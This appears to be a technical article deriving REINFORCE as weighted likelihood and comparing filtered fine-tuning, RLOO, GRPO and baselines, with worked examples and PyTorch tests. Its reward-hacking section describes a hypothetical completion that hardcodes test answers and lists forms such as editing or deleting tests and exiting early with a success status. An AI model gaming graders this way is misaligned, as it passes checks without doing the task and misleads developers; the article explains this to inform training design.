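# Policy gradients as weighted likelihood: REINFORCE, filtered fine-tuning, PPO and reward hacking

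## What training on sampled outputs involves

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, then post-train it to follow instructions, solve problems or write working code. Much of post-training now uses text the model itself generated. Developers sample answers to a set of prompts, grade them, and adjust the model to make the better answers more likely. Some versions of this are called reinforcement learning and others supervised fine-tuning, though they share most of their arithmetic. Anyone who builds or judges such a run has to consider which method to use and whether the run can teach the model to earn high grades without doing the task.

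### One step of a run

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reduce the common procedure to four operations: picking a prompt, sampling several answers from the current model, computing a weight for each answer from its grade, and making an ordinary supervised update on the weighted answers.

Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The prompt also includes three tests: the function should return 2 for [3, 1, 2], 5 for [5], and 2.5 for [4, 1, 3, 2]. The run samples four completions, where a completion is one whole output for one prompt.

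- Completion A sorts the list and returns the middle element, or the average of the middle two when the length is even.
- Completion B sorts the list and returns a single element whatever the length, so it fails on the list of four.
- Completion C omits the sorting and fails on the first list.
- Completion D calculates nothing. It compares the input with the three lists in the prompt and returns the matching answer.

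A grader then gives each completion a number, the reward. Here the grader is a program that runs the three tests and returns 1 if all pass and 0 otherwise, so A and D get 1 while B and C get 0. Other runs use a checker for mathematical answers or a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

The simplest choice of weight is the reward itself, which makes the step REINFORCE, a method Ronald Williams published in 1992. Many runs first subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the group's average reward, and the resulting weight is usually called the advantage. The average here is 0.5, so the weights are +0.5 for A and D and −0.5 for B and C.

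For each completion, the training software computes a gradient, which is the direction to move the model's parameters to make that completion more probable. It multiplies each gradient by the completion's weight, averages the four results and moves the parameters a small distance along that average. A positive weight pushes a completion's probability up, a negative weight pushes it down, and a completion with weight zero contributes nothing. Real runs do this for many prompts at once, then repeat it with new samples.

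The policy is the language model seen as a probability distribution over completions given a prompt. For the median prompt, it might put 30 per cent of its probability on programs like A and 5 per cent on programs like D. The pass rate is the probability that the grader accepts a completion sampled for a given prompt. Two passes out of four suggest a pass rate of about 0.5, with a standard error of around 0.25. Davis and Recht define the pass rate as the probability of a correct answer, but in practice correct means accepted by the grader, so programs like D count as much as programs like A. They also point out that, whatever the weights, training on correct answers cannot begin if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer to the prompt.

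### The log-probability of a completion and the cross-entropy loss

The model assigns a probability to each next token given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole completion is the product of these, and its logarithm is therefore a sum. Writing x for the prompt, y for a completion of n tokens and π for the policy:

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

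Suppose a completion has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The probability of the completion is their product, 0.36. Their logarithms are −0.69, −0.22 and −0.11, which sum to −1.02, the logarithm of 0.36. Using the sum also keeps the numbers manageable. A completion of 500 tokens at 0.9 each has a probability of about 10⁻²³ and a log-probability of about −53.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning takes a supplied dataset of prompts and outputs and adjusts the model's parameters to raise the total log-probability of those outputs. Programmers write this as minimising the cross-entropy loss, which at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token. The three-token completion above therefore has a loss of 1.02. Lambert (2026), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that this is the pretraining loss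 with one practical change. The software masks the prompt's tokens, so the model is trained to predict only the answers.

Many implementations average the loss over a completion's tokens instead of summing it as the formula does, which gives each token of a shorter completion a larger gradient. In Lambert's example of two equally weighted completions, each token of the four-token completion receives a gradient of 0.25, while each token of the seven-token completion receives about 0.14.

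The cross-entropy loss does not depend on whether a person wrote the output, another model generated it, or the model in training sampled it. In the step above, the gradient for completion A is exactly the one supervised fine-tuning would use if A were in its dataset. As Davis and Recht put it, most reinforcement learning on language models looks like supervised learning on outputs that the model itself generated.

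### Treating the completion as one action

Reinforcement learning developed around problems with many steps. A program balancing a pole on a cart observes the cart's state, pushes left or right, observes the new state, and collects a reward for each step the pole stays up. One can make language generation fit this framework by treating each token as an action and each unfinished text as a state. Textbooks often do this, and PPO, a widely used method more complex than REINFORCE, uses the same formulation.

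Most of the machinery is unnecessary for a run like the median example. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that it makes more sense to treat the entire completion as a single action taken in response to the prompt, since the reward belongs to the full output and no individual token earns a true reward of its own. Theorists call this a bandit problem. The environment also adds no randomness during a completion, because the next state is just the old text with one more token on the end.

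The two views give the same update in the simplest case, where only the last token carries a reward and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. In the token-by-token view, each token's gradient is weighted by the total reward that arrives from that token onwards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, shows that in this case the total is the same for every token and equals the reward of the whole completion. Factoring this shared weight out of the sum leaves the gradient of the completion's log-probability, multiplied by the completion's reward.

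However, this approach assigns credit crudely. Completion B sorts the list correctly and goes wrong only in its return line, yet a negative weight lowers the probability of the sorting line as well as the mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as an open research problem for long completions with one final reward. Some of the error averages out over many samples, because correct sorting lines appear more often in programs that pass, but longer completions require more samples.

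The single-action view fits less well in two kinds of run. In the first, the grader scores intermediate steps of a solution, so different tokens have different rewards ahead of them. In the second, a coding agent alternates between generating text and running commands, and each command's output enters the context before the agent generates more text. Lambert suggests that weighing early and late rewards differently, which almost no one does for single answers, may become relevant again for such agents.

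### Who sampled the outputs, and how far the model has moved

A completion is on-policy when it comes from the current model, and off-policy when it comes from an older version or a different model. In the first step of the median run, completions A to D are on-policy. If the engineer stores them and trains on them again a thousand steps later, they are off-policy, even though the model that produced them has the same name as the current one.

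Writers use "on-policy" and "off-policy" more loosely than this, and the same dataset can get both labels. *Post-Training, Finetuning, and Steering* (2026), a guide to training data that draws on robotics, calls data on-policy if the starting policy collected it. Lambert describes similar usage in work on human preferences, where anything sampled from the checkpoint before training counts as on-policy. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classes replayed outputs of earlier policies as off-policy. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) classes PPO and its relative GRPO as on-policy, even though both take several gradient steps on each batch of samples, on the grounds that they correct for a small drift within one batch.

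Being on-policy is probably better treated as a matter of degree than as a yes-or-no property. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, study a version of REINFORCE that refreshes the sampling model once every S gradient steps. When S is 1, every sample comes from the current model, and as S grows the samples get staler. If a run is described only as "on-policy", it is useful to ask which checkpoint generated the samples and how many steps ago.

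The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far a model has moved during training. It compares the trained model's distribution over outputs with that of a reference model, usually the model before the run began, and is zero when the two are the same. If half of the reference model's answers to the prompt that asks for a median call a library function and half sort by hand, and after training the shares are 90 and 10 per cent, the divergence of the trained model from the reference for this choice is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The divergence of the reference from the trained model is 0.51, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance, though engineers often call it one. For full completions, training software estimates it by sampling from the trained model and averaging the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. Many runs subtract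 a multiple of it from the reward to keep the model near its starting point.

### Reward hacking

Completion D, which special-cases the test inputs, earned the same reward as completion A, and the training step gave both the same weight. Earning a high reward in a way the designer did not intend is called reward hacking. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, lists special-casing the test inputs among its known forms in software tasks, along with editing or deleting the tests and exiting early with a success status. Gui notes that the reward specifies only part of what the designer wants, so training reinforces behaviour that satisfies the reward but violates the designer's intent just as it reinforces a real solution.

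Deciding whether an output is a hack can take judgement, so researchers who count hacks need a written rule. For coding answers, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses a rubric from earlier work that counts an answer as a hack if it hardcodes the tests or passes them in any other way without solving the task. The rubric is based on what the program does, so it can be applied without deciding whether the model "meant" to cheat, and it applies equally to an output from a person or another model.

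### Three questions behind two labels

The usual definitions of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning combine several facts about a training run. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the distinction commonly drawn in the current literature, that supervised fine-tuning trains on answers from experts, while reinforcement learning follows a reward and updates the model from its own generations. These definitions fit two common cases, but they don't clearly cover a run that samples programs from the model, discards those that fail the tests, and trains on the rest with the cross-entropy loss.

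Training on sampled outputs is common. Lambert calls the recipe rejection sampling, which involves sampling perhaps 10 to 30 completions for each prompt, scoring them, and running standard fine-tuning on the best. A description of any run is clearer if it states separately who or what wrote the outputs, how they were selected, and which loss was used.

| Run | Who wrote the outputs | How selection works | Loss |
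|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human demonstrations | People | People choose what to include | Cross-entropy |
| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions | Another model | Often a grader, sometimes nothing | Cross-entropy |
| Filtered fine-tuning | The model itself | A grader keeps passes or top scores | Cross-entropy |
| REINFORCE | The model itself | All completions enter, with weights from the grader | Weighted log-probability |

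Zhao and colleagues make a similar separation in their survey. They first consider where the outputs come from, then how the training signal attaches to them, and regard the algebraic form of the loss as less fundamental than either. Some experimental evidence supports separating the source of the outputs from the loss. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trained models to reason more briefly, using the same supervised loss but varying how the samples were collected. When the run kept resampling from the current model, answers got shorter quickly and accuracy held. A variant that trained for an epoch on a fixed set of samples, and repeated this seven times, shortened answers only modestly and lost a good deal of accuracy. The experiment covers one narrow task, but the loss cannot explain so large a difference, because both runs used the same one.

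For reward hacking, the most relevant column is the one on selection. In filtered fine-tuning on the median prompt, the grader keeps A and D, and the software then trains the model on both as if a programmer had supplied them. The loss contains no reward, so the tests affect training only through which programs they let into the data. The loss has the same name whether the programs were all checked by hand or include D, yet the belief that supervised fine-tuning is safer usually rests on that name. A training log entry such as "supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 solutions" omits the most important fact here, which is whether anything besides the tests determined which solutions were included.

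## Deriving the REINFORCE update and reading it as weighted likelihood

The step in the median example multiplied each completion's gradient by a weight and averaged the results. Gradient ascent on the average reward gives this rule, and the full derivation is short.

### From average reward to a weighted log-probability

Fix one prompt x. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, r(y) for the reward of completion y, and ∇ for the gradient with respect to θ. The average reward J adds up, over every completion the model could generate, the probability of that completion times its reward:

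J = Σ π(y | x) r(y)

The rewards do not depend on θ, so only the probabilities change when θ does:

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y | x)

Nobody can compute this sum, because it runs over every possible text. Sampling could estimate it if each term contained the factor π(y | x), since an average over samples estimates a sum weighted by probability. The chain rule supplies the missing factor. The derivative of log p is 1/p, so ∇log π = ∇π / π, and therefore

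∇π(y | x) = π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x)

Putting this into the previous line gives

∇J = Σ π(y | x) r(y) ∇log π(y | x)

This is the average of r(y) ∇log π(y | x) over completions sampled from the model. An engineer can estimate it by sampling a few completions, multiplying the gradient of each completion's log-probability by that completion's reward, and averaging. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals ∇J on average, though any one estimate may be far off. The factor ∇log π(y | x) is the supervised fine-tuning gradient for y, so each sampled completion contributes that gradient times its reward to the update.

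The grader never needs a derivative, because the reward enters only as a number.

Lambert repeats the derivation for a sequence in which the model's actions alternate with responses from an environment. The log-probability of the whole sequence then includes terms for the environment's responses, but those terms do not depend on θ, so their gradient is zero. For a coding agent, the output of the commands it runs should therefore contribute nothing to the update, and the software can mask that text as it masks the prompt.

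### Where the weighted-likelihood reading comes from

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, derived the update for small neural networks whose units produce random outputs. Each parameter changes by the product of a learning rate, the reward minus a baseline, and the derivative of the output's log-probability with respect to that parameter. Subtracting the baseline does not change the average update as long as the baseline does not depend on that output. Williams proved that the average update never points in a direction that lowers the expected reward, and that if all parameters share one learning rate, the average update equals that rate times the gradient of the expected reward.

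The paper also covers an episode of several steps with a single reward at the end, where the update sums the log-probability derivatives over the steps. A completion of many tokens with one grade is such an episode. Williams also points out that for a unit with two possible outputs, rewards of 1 or 0, and no baseline, the update matches an older rule called linear reward-inaction, which leaves the probabilities unchanged after a reward of 0. Filtered fine-tuning likewise makes no update for rejected completions.

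In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) arrived at weighted likelihood without starting from a gradient. They gave conditions under which Hinton's 1989 relative payoff procedure is guaranteed to raise the average reward, even when it changes the parameters a lot. Their proof relates the procedure to expectation-maximization, a statistical method that fits a model through repeated maximum-likelihood steps.

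An argument of this kind is easy to write down for a language model. Suppose no reward is negative, and weight each completion's old probability by its reward, so that q(y) = π_old(y) r(y) / J_old. These numbers add up to 1, so q is itself a distribution over completions. Then

log(J_new / J_old) ≥ Σ q(y) log π_new(y) − Σ q(y) log π_old(y)

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is the gain in reward-weighted log-likelihood. Any new model that fits the reward-weighted completions better than the old one therefore has a higher average reward, however far its parameters have moved. This guarantee requires the exact distribution q, but a real run has only a finite sample from it.

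In *Reinforcement learning by reward-weighted regression for operational space control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) generalised Dayan and Hinton's framework for robots. They reduced learning from immediate rewards to regression weighted by those rewards. If the grader gives only 1 or 0, the reward-weighted distribution q is the distribution of accepted completions, and fitting a model to q is filtered fine-tuning.

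### An example with three completions

We can work out the gradients by hand for a prompt with only three possible completions. The model gives A a probability of 0.18, B 0.02 and C 0.80. The grader gives A and B a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0, so the pass rate is 0.2.

The parameters here are three numbers called logits, one for each completion, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. For a softmax, the gradient of a completion's log-probability is 1 minus its probability in its own position, and minus the other completion's probability in each other position:

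- ∇log π(A) = (0.82, −0.02, −0.80)
- ∇log π(B) = (−0.18, 0.98, −0.80)

The policy gradient weights each of these by probability times reward. C has a reward of 0 and drops out:

0.18 × (0.82, −0.02, −0.80) + 0.02 × (−0.18, 0.98, −0.80) = (0.144, 0.016, −0.160)

Now filter instead. Among accepted completions, A makes up 90 per cent and B 10 per cent, so the gradient of their average log-likelihood is

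0.9 × (0.82, −0.02, −0.80) + 0.1 × (−0.18, 0.98, −0.80) = (0.72, 0.08, −0.80)

Every entry is five times larger than before, because this gradient is the policy gradient divided by the pass rate of 0.2. Davis and Recht prove in general that the average gradient over accepted samples is the gradient of the logarithm of the pass rate, which equals the gradient of the pass rate divided by the pass rate. For a single prompt, this division only changes the step size, but with many prompts it also changes how much weight each one gets.

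The filtered data contain no examples of C, but C's logit still gets the largest update, which is downwards, because the three probabilities must add up to 1. A's logit rises nine times as fast as B's, although both earned the same reward, only because the model samples A nine times as often.

### Weights for a group of four

Most methods in this family keep the log-probability gradient and change only the weight. Suppose the run samples four completions for a prompt and only the first passes, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. In the table, p is the pass rate, and the last column gives the average gradient over many groups of four, with any number of passes.

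| Weighting | Weights in this group | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning, divided by all four samples | 1, 0, 0, 0 | ∇p |
| REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 | 1, −1, −1, −1 | 2∇p |
| Reward minus the group's mean | 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | 0.75∇p |
| Leave-one-out baseline (RLOO) | 1, −1/3, −1/3, −1/3 | ∇p |
| GRPO | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | ∇p times a factor that depends on p |

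RLOO subtracts from each reward the average reward of the other completions in the group. That average is 0 for the passing completion and 1/3 for each failing one. Lambert shows that this is the same as subtracting the mean reward of the whole group and then multiplying by K/(K − 1), where K is the group size. Here that factor is 4/3.

GRPO subtracts the mean, 0.25, and divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.433 under the population formula used in the table. The sample formula divides by three instead of four inside the square root and gives 0.5, which makes the weights 1.5 and −0.5. The machine-learning library PyTorch uses the sample formula by default, so the weights in two GRPO implementations can differ by the ratio of 0.5 to 0.433.

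Filtered fine-tuning also comes in two versions. Ordinary training software averages the loss over the examples in the dataset, so it divides by 1, the number of completions that passed, and that completion's weight relative to the other rows becomes 4. This again divides by the pass rate, here estimated from four samples.

The weights differ widely, but the gradient in the last column has the same direction in every row. Davis and Recht prove that if a completion's weight depends only on its own reward and on how many of the others passed, the average gradient is ∇p times a number that depends on p. The methods still differ in how noisy a single group's gradient is and in how much weight they give each prompt.

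*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, made a similar comparison earlier. It describes each method by its data source, its reward function and a "gradient coefficient" that multiplies each token's log-probability gradient. The coefficient is always 1 for supervised fine-tuning on a supplied dataset. For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, it is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. PPO uses an advantage for each token, and GRPO uses the group advantage plus a term for the KL penalty.

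That last term, β(π_ref / π − 1), varies from token to token. Here β sets the strength of the penalty, π_ref is the token's probability under the reference model, and π is its probability under the current one. With β at 0.1, a token whose probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25 has 0.1 added to its weight, while one that has risen from 0.25 to 0.5 has 0.05 subtracted. The table above gives each completion a single weight, so it describes GRPO exactly only when the penalty is switched off.

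*DeepSeekMath* also simplifies the comparison by assuming one update per batch of samples, so the model being trained is the same as the model that sampled the data, and PPO's clipping has no effect. The paper divides each completion's gradient by the completion's length, which Lambert attributes to common practice in code rather than to the formal derivation.

### The loss in code

Training libraries minimise a loss and compute its gradient automatically, so the programmer needs a function whose gradient is minus the weighted sum above. Lambert's version takes three lines. This one does the same job, with `logits[:, t]` holding the scores for the token at position t:

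```python
import torch
import torch.nn.functional as F

def weighted_loss(logits, tokens, mask, weights):
    logp = logits.log_softmax(-1)
    logp = logp.gather(-1, tokens.unsqueeze(-1)).squeeze(-1)
    return -(weights * (logp * mask).sum(-1)).mean()
```

The mask is 1 for tokens of the completion and 0 for padding and the prompt. The test compares the gradient with that of PyTorch's own cross-entropy, using the RLOO weights from the table:

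```python
torch.manual_seed(0)
logits = torch.randn(4, 6, 10).double().requires_grad_()
tokens = torch.randint(10, (4, 6))
mask = torch.ones(4, 6).double()
mask[1, 4:] = 0                       # one shorter completion
w = torch.tensor([1, -1/3, -1/3, -1/3]).double()

ce = F.cross_entropy(logits.transpose(1, 2), tokens, reduction="none")
ce_loss = (w * (ce * mask).sum(-1)).mean()

g1, = torch.autograd.grad(weighted_loss(logits, tokens, mask, w), logits)
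g2, = torch.autograd.grad(ce_loss, logits)
assert torch.allclose(g1, g2)
```

This catches mistakes in signs, masks and averaging, but it would pass even if the derivation were wrong. A second test checks the derivation itself on the three-completion example. It differentiates the average reward directly and compares the result with the log-probability form:

```python
z = torch.tensor([0.18, 0.02, 0.80]).double().log().requires_grad_()
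r = torch.tensor([1, 1, 0]).double()
p = z.softmax(-1)

direct, = torch.autograd.grad((p * r).sum(), z, retain_graph=True)
pg, = torch.autograd.grad((p.detach() * r * p.log()).sum(), z)
assert torch.allclose(direct, pg)     # (0.144, 0.016, -0.160)
```

The call to `detach` makes PyTorch treat the sampling probabilities as constants. A real run draws samples instead of multiplying by these probabilities, so it doesn't need to detach them, but the weights must still be constants. If a programmer computes a weight from the model's own probabilities and forgets to detach it, PyTorch differentiates the weight too, and the update no longer matches the one derived above.

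### Where the equivalence stops

The two gradients in the three-completion example point in the same direction at the model's current parameters. After one update their directions can differ, because the policy gradient averages over samples from the model, which has changed.

Suppose the engineer adds the filtered gradient (0.72, 0.08, −0.80) to the logits. The probabilities become 0.49, 0.03 and 0.48. The stored dataset still contains A and B in the ratio 90 to 10, so it gives a gradient of (0.41, 0.07, −0.48). A fresh sample, filtered the same way, would contain them in the ratio 94 to 6 and give (0.45, 0.03, −0.48). The upward gradient on B is more than twice as large with the stored data as with fresh data, and with further steps on the same dataset the model settles at the proportions of the old sample. Correcting for the difference would require importance ratios, which compare each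 completion's probability under the new and old models.

*DeepSeekMath* isolates this effect by training a 1.3-billion-parameter model in two ways with the same 1-or-0 coefficient. One run sampled from the starting model throughout, and the other sampled from the current model. The two runs did about equally well early on, when the two sampling models were still nearly identical, but later the run that sampled from the current model was well ahead. The model is small and from 2024, but the result is consistent with the calculation.

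Negative weights are a second departure from ordinary likelihood. A negative weight can't be read as the number of times an example appears in a dataset, and a guarantee of the kind Dayan and Hinton proved no longer holds, because q is no longer a distribution. Negative weights also make training on a fixed set riskier. With a positive weight, the loss on a completion cannot fall below zero, which it reaches when the model gives that completion a probability of 1. With a weight of −1, the loss is log π(y), which has no lower limit. It is −4.6 at a probability of 0.01 and −13.8 at one in a million, and the push on the completion's logit stays at almost full strength as the probability falls. Fresh sampling limits the damage, since a completion with a probability of one in a million is rarely sampled and pushed down again.

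Engineers used to supervised training may also misread the loss that the software prints. In supervised training the dataset stays fixed, so a falling loss means that the model fits it better. Here the data change with the model. In the three-completion example with weights of 1 and 0, the average printed loss is minus the sum of π(y) log π(y) over the passing completions:

| Probabilities of A, B, C | Pass rate | Average printed loss |
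|---|---|---|
| 0.18, 0.02, 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.39 |
| 0.45, 0.05, 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 0.90, 0.10, 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.33 |

The pass rate rises throughout, while the loss goes up and then down. Some software prints an even less informative loss, which Lambert gives in a common form as minus the advantage times the importance ratio. The ratio is 1 at the first update on each batch. If the advantages in each group add up to zero, as they do for RLOO and GRPO, and every completion counts equally, the printed loss at that update is exactly zero however good the model is. The gradient is usually not zero, so the model still learns. The average reward on fresh samples is the better number to plot.

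### Supervised fine-tuning read as a policy gradient

The derivation also works in reverse. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, begin with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a reference answer y* and rewrite its gradient as an average over the model's own samples:

∇log π(y* | x) = Σ π(y | x) × [1 if y = y*, else 0] / π(y | x) × ∇log π(y | x)

Only the term for y* is nonzero, and its probability cancels. The right-hand side can be read as a policy gradient in which the reward is 1 for reproducing the reference exactly and 0 for anything else, and each completion is also weighted by one over its probability.

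The reading assumes that each prompt has one reference answer and that the model gives it nonzero probability. It also treats the completions as samples from the current model, although supervised fine-tuning involves no sampling. Wu and colleagues say the equivalence holds under certain assumptions and call it a theoretical lens.

Davis and Recht describe a procedure that would actually do the sampling, by drawing completions until one exactly matches the reference and then taking a supervised step on it. In this sense, supervised fine-tuning is filtered fine-tuning with a grader that accepts only the reference. The procedure is impractical, since the 500-token completion mentioned earlier would take about 10²³ attempts.

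Wu and colleagues use the reading to explain why supervised fine-tuning often generalises less well than reinforcement learning. They argue that when the model gives the reference a low probability, the inverse weight becomes very large, which makes the gradient excessive and training unstable. The three-completion example supports only part of this. The inverse weight is 5.6 with A as the reference and 50 with B, but the supervised gradients worked out above have lengths of 1.15 and 1.28, because B's low probability cancels its large weight. In a full network the gradient's size also depends on how the parameters affect the logits, but the inverse weight alone does not make it explode. Compared with a policy gradient that has the same exact-match reward, however, supervised fine-tuning does push much harder towards references to which the model gives a low probability.

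Their remedy, dynamic fine-tuning, multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gives that token, and treats that probability as a constant when differentiating. Since π ∇log π equals ∇π, by the identity at the start of the derivation, the method follows the gradient of the reference tokens' probabilities instead of their log probabilities. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small language model for mathematics, on 100,000 worked solutions. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 15.9 per cent to 18.0 per cent with standard fine-tuning and to 31.6 per cent with dynamic fine-tuning.

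Later results suggest that the advantage depends heavily on the set-up. *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same rewriting but scales down only tokens whose probability falls below a threshold, and it adds groups of answers from several sources. For comparison, Gan and colleagues also ran dynamic fine-tuning with the same small model and training collection as Wu and colleagues. On AMC 2023 competition problems, Wu and colleagues had reported 18.8 per cent for standard fine-tuning and 38.1 for dynamic fine-tuning, while Gan and colleagues measured 31.3 and 36.4. On the Minerva Math benchmark, Gan and colleagues found almost no difference (24.0 and 23.8). The untrained model also scored about 11 points higher on AMC 2023 in their evaluation, so at least part of the discrepancy comes from how the two groups tested their models.

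## Choosing a baseline and measuring the variance it leaves

The weightings compared above have the same average gradient direction, but each training step uses only one group of samples per prompt, and the gradient from one group can be far from the average. Baselines reduce the variance of the gradient estimate, defined here as the average squared difference between the estimate and its mean, summed over all parameters.

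### Why subtracting a baseline leaves the average unchanged

Subtracting a number b from every reward changes the average update by minus the average of b ∇log π(y | x). That average is zero:

Σ π(y | x) b ∇log π(y | x) = b Σ ∇π(y | x) = b ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the identity π ∇log π = ∇π, and the last uses the fact that the probabilities always add up to 1. If b is random but independent of y, the average of b ∇log π is the product of the two averages, and the average of ∇log π is still zero. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) allows a baseline to depend on the prompt and on anything else that is independent of the completion given the prompt. A bad baseline that meets this condition adds variance but no bias.

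### The leave-one-out baseline

The average reward of the other K − 1 completions in a prompt's group can serve as the baseline for completion i. The run samples them independently of completion i, so the proof applies to their average. *ARMS* (2021) credits this leave-one-out estimator to Salimans and Knowles (2014) and to Kool and colleagues (2019), and Ahmadian and colleagues brought Kool's version to language models.

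With r̄ for the mean reward of the whole group, the other rewards add up to K r̄ − rᵢ, and the weight becomes

rᵢ − (K r̄ − rᵢ) / (K − 1) = K / (K − 1) × (rᵢ − r̄)

This is the K/(K − 1) rule given earlier. Leaving each completion's own reward in its baseline multiplies the average gradient by (K − 1)/K without changing its direction, which explains the factor of 0.75 in the earlier table of weights. If every prompt has the same K, a slightly larger learning rate makes up the difference. If K varies between prompts, the shrinkage varies too, and multiplying by K/(K − 1) is worth keeping.

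Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, has a different effect because the divisor depends on the rewards. In a group of 16, dividing multiplies the weights by 4.1 if one completion passes and by 2 if eight do. Prompts with different pass rates then count differently in the batch, so training optimizes a different objective, which a later section derives. *SERA* (2026) notes, for a related method, that prompts' gradients point in different directions, so a factor that depends on the pass rate can change the direction of their sum.

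Independence can fail in less obvious ways. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) describes a reward that depends partly on the other samples in the group. The other samples' rewards then depend on completion i, so their plain average is no longer a valid baseline for it. Calculating those rewards without completion i fixes this. A grader that ranks the group or gives a bonus for diversity would need the same fix. Removing duplicates before averaging also causes a problem, because the remaining samples are no longer independent. *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (2020) derives a correction for the case where the sampler never draws the same output twice.

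### The mean reward can be a poor baseline

Consider a model with one logit and two outputs. It gives the first output with probability p and earns a reward of 1 for it, and gives the second with probability 1 − p and earns 0. The gradients of the two log-probabilities are 1 − p and −p. With baseline b, a single sample gives one of two estimates:

- (1 − b)(1 − p) if the output passes
- b p if it fails

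The two possible gradient estimates have mean p(1 − p) for any baseline b. They differ by 1 − p − b, so the variance is p(1 − p)(1 − p − b)².

| Pass rate | Baseline | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | none | 0.80 | 0 | 0.102 |
| 0.2 | 0.2, the mean reward | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.058 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.8 | none | 0.20 | 0 | 0.0064 |
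| 0.8 | 0.8, the mean reward | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.058 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |

At a pass rate of 0.8, subtracting the mean reward makes the variance nine times larger, because the rare failure has a large gradient and the subtraction also gives it a large weight. In this example, subtracting the mean reduces the variance only when the pass rate is below two thirds.

The best constant baseline follows from a short calculation. Write s for ∇log π(y | x). The variance is the average of (r − b)²‖s‖² minus the squared length of the true gradient, which does not depend on b. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

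b* = average of r‖s‖² / average of ‖s‖²

This baseline is an average reward that gives more weight to completions with larger gradients. In the example it equals 1 − p, so both estimates equal the true gradient and there is no variance. *DORA* (2026) writes the same result as the mean reward plus a correction for how strongly reward correlates with gradient size. The correction is +0.6 at a pass rate of 0.2 and −0.6 at 0.8.

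A baseline can remove all the variance when there are two outputs and one parameter, but generally not otherwise. In the earlier example with three completions, the variance is 0.222 without a baseline, 0.128 with the mean reward as the baseline, and 0.0013 with the best baseline of 0.82. A little variance remains because A and B both pass but move the logits in different directions.

The two-output example is probably more extreme than what happens in language models. At a pass rate of 0.8, the two-output model produces the same output most of the time, and that output has a small gradient. A language model can pass a prompt in a huge number of ways, each of them improbable, so passing completions have large gradients too. If every completion had the same gradient length, b* would be exactly the mean reward, and subtracting it would multiply the variance by about 1 − p, a reduction of roughly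 80 per cent at a pass rate of 0.8.

Real groups fall between these cases, so several research teams have tried to approximate b*. Calculating it exactly requires the gradient length for every completion, which ordinary training software does not compute. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) assumes that squared gradient length is proportional to the number of tokens, which turns b* into an average reward weighted by token count. The method's single-attempt accuracy on mathematics differed from GRPO's by about half a point or less (68.5 against 68.0 per cent on AIME 2024, 50.0 against 50.2 on AIME 2025). GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so these differences cannot be attributed to the baseline alone.

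Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Optimal Token Baseline* that the length assumption can fail, since longer completions in a group had smaller estimated gradients. They instead estimate squared gradient length from the model's output probabilities. A token with probability π contributes 1 − 2π plus the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens. This contribution is near zero when the model was confident of the token. Their method uses a separate baseline at each token position, weighting rewards by the total accumulated so far. Training Qwen3-8B-Base with groups of 16, they report a peak AIME 2025 score of 30.3 per cent, against 24.4 for leave-one-out and 25.3 for GRPO. Peak scores don't reflect later collapses in training, so the gap between the final models may be larger. A single gradient-weighted baseline for the whole completion reached 30.1 on AIME 2025, but 33.1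 on AIME 2024, where the per-token baseline reached 37.3.

If the software can provide gradient lengths, the extra computation can be small. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) accumulates two sums during one backward pass, one of reward times gradient and one of the gradients alone. After the pass, the software calculates the baseline b and subtracts b times the second sum from the first.

These weighted baselines usually include the completion's own reward, which biases the gradient as well as rescaling it. With length weights, by the algebra above, this multiplies each completion's weight in the gradient by one minus its share of the group's tokens. A completion with half the tokens has its weight halved, while one with a tenth keeps 90 per cent. Leaving each completion out of its own weighted average removes this bias.

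### What drives the variance in language models

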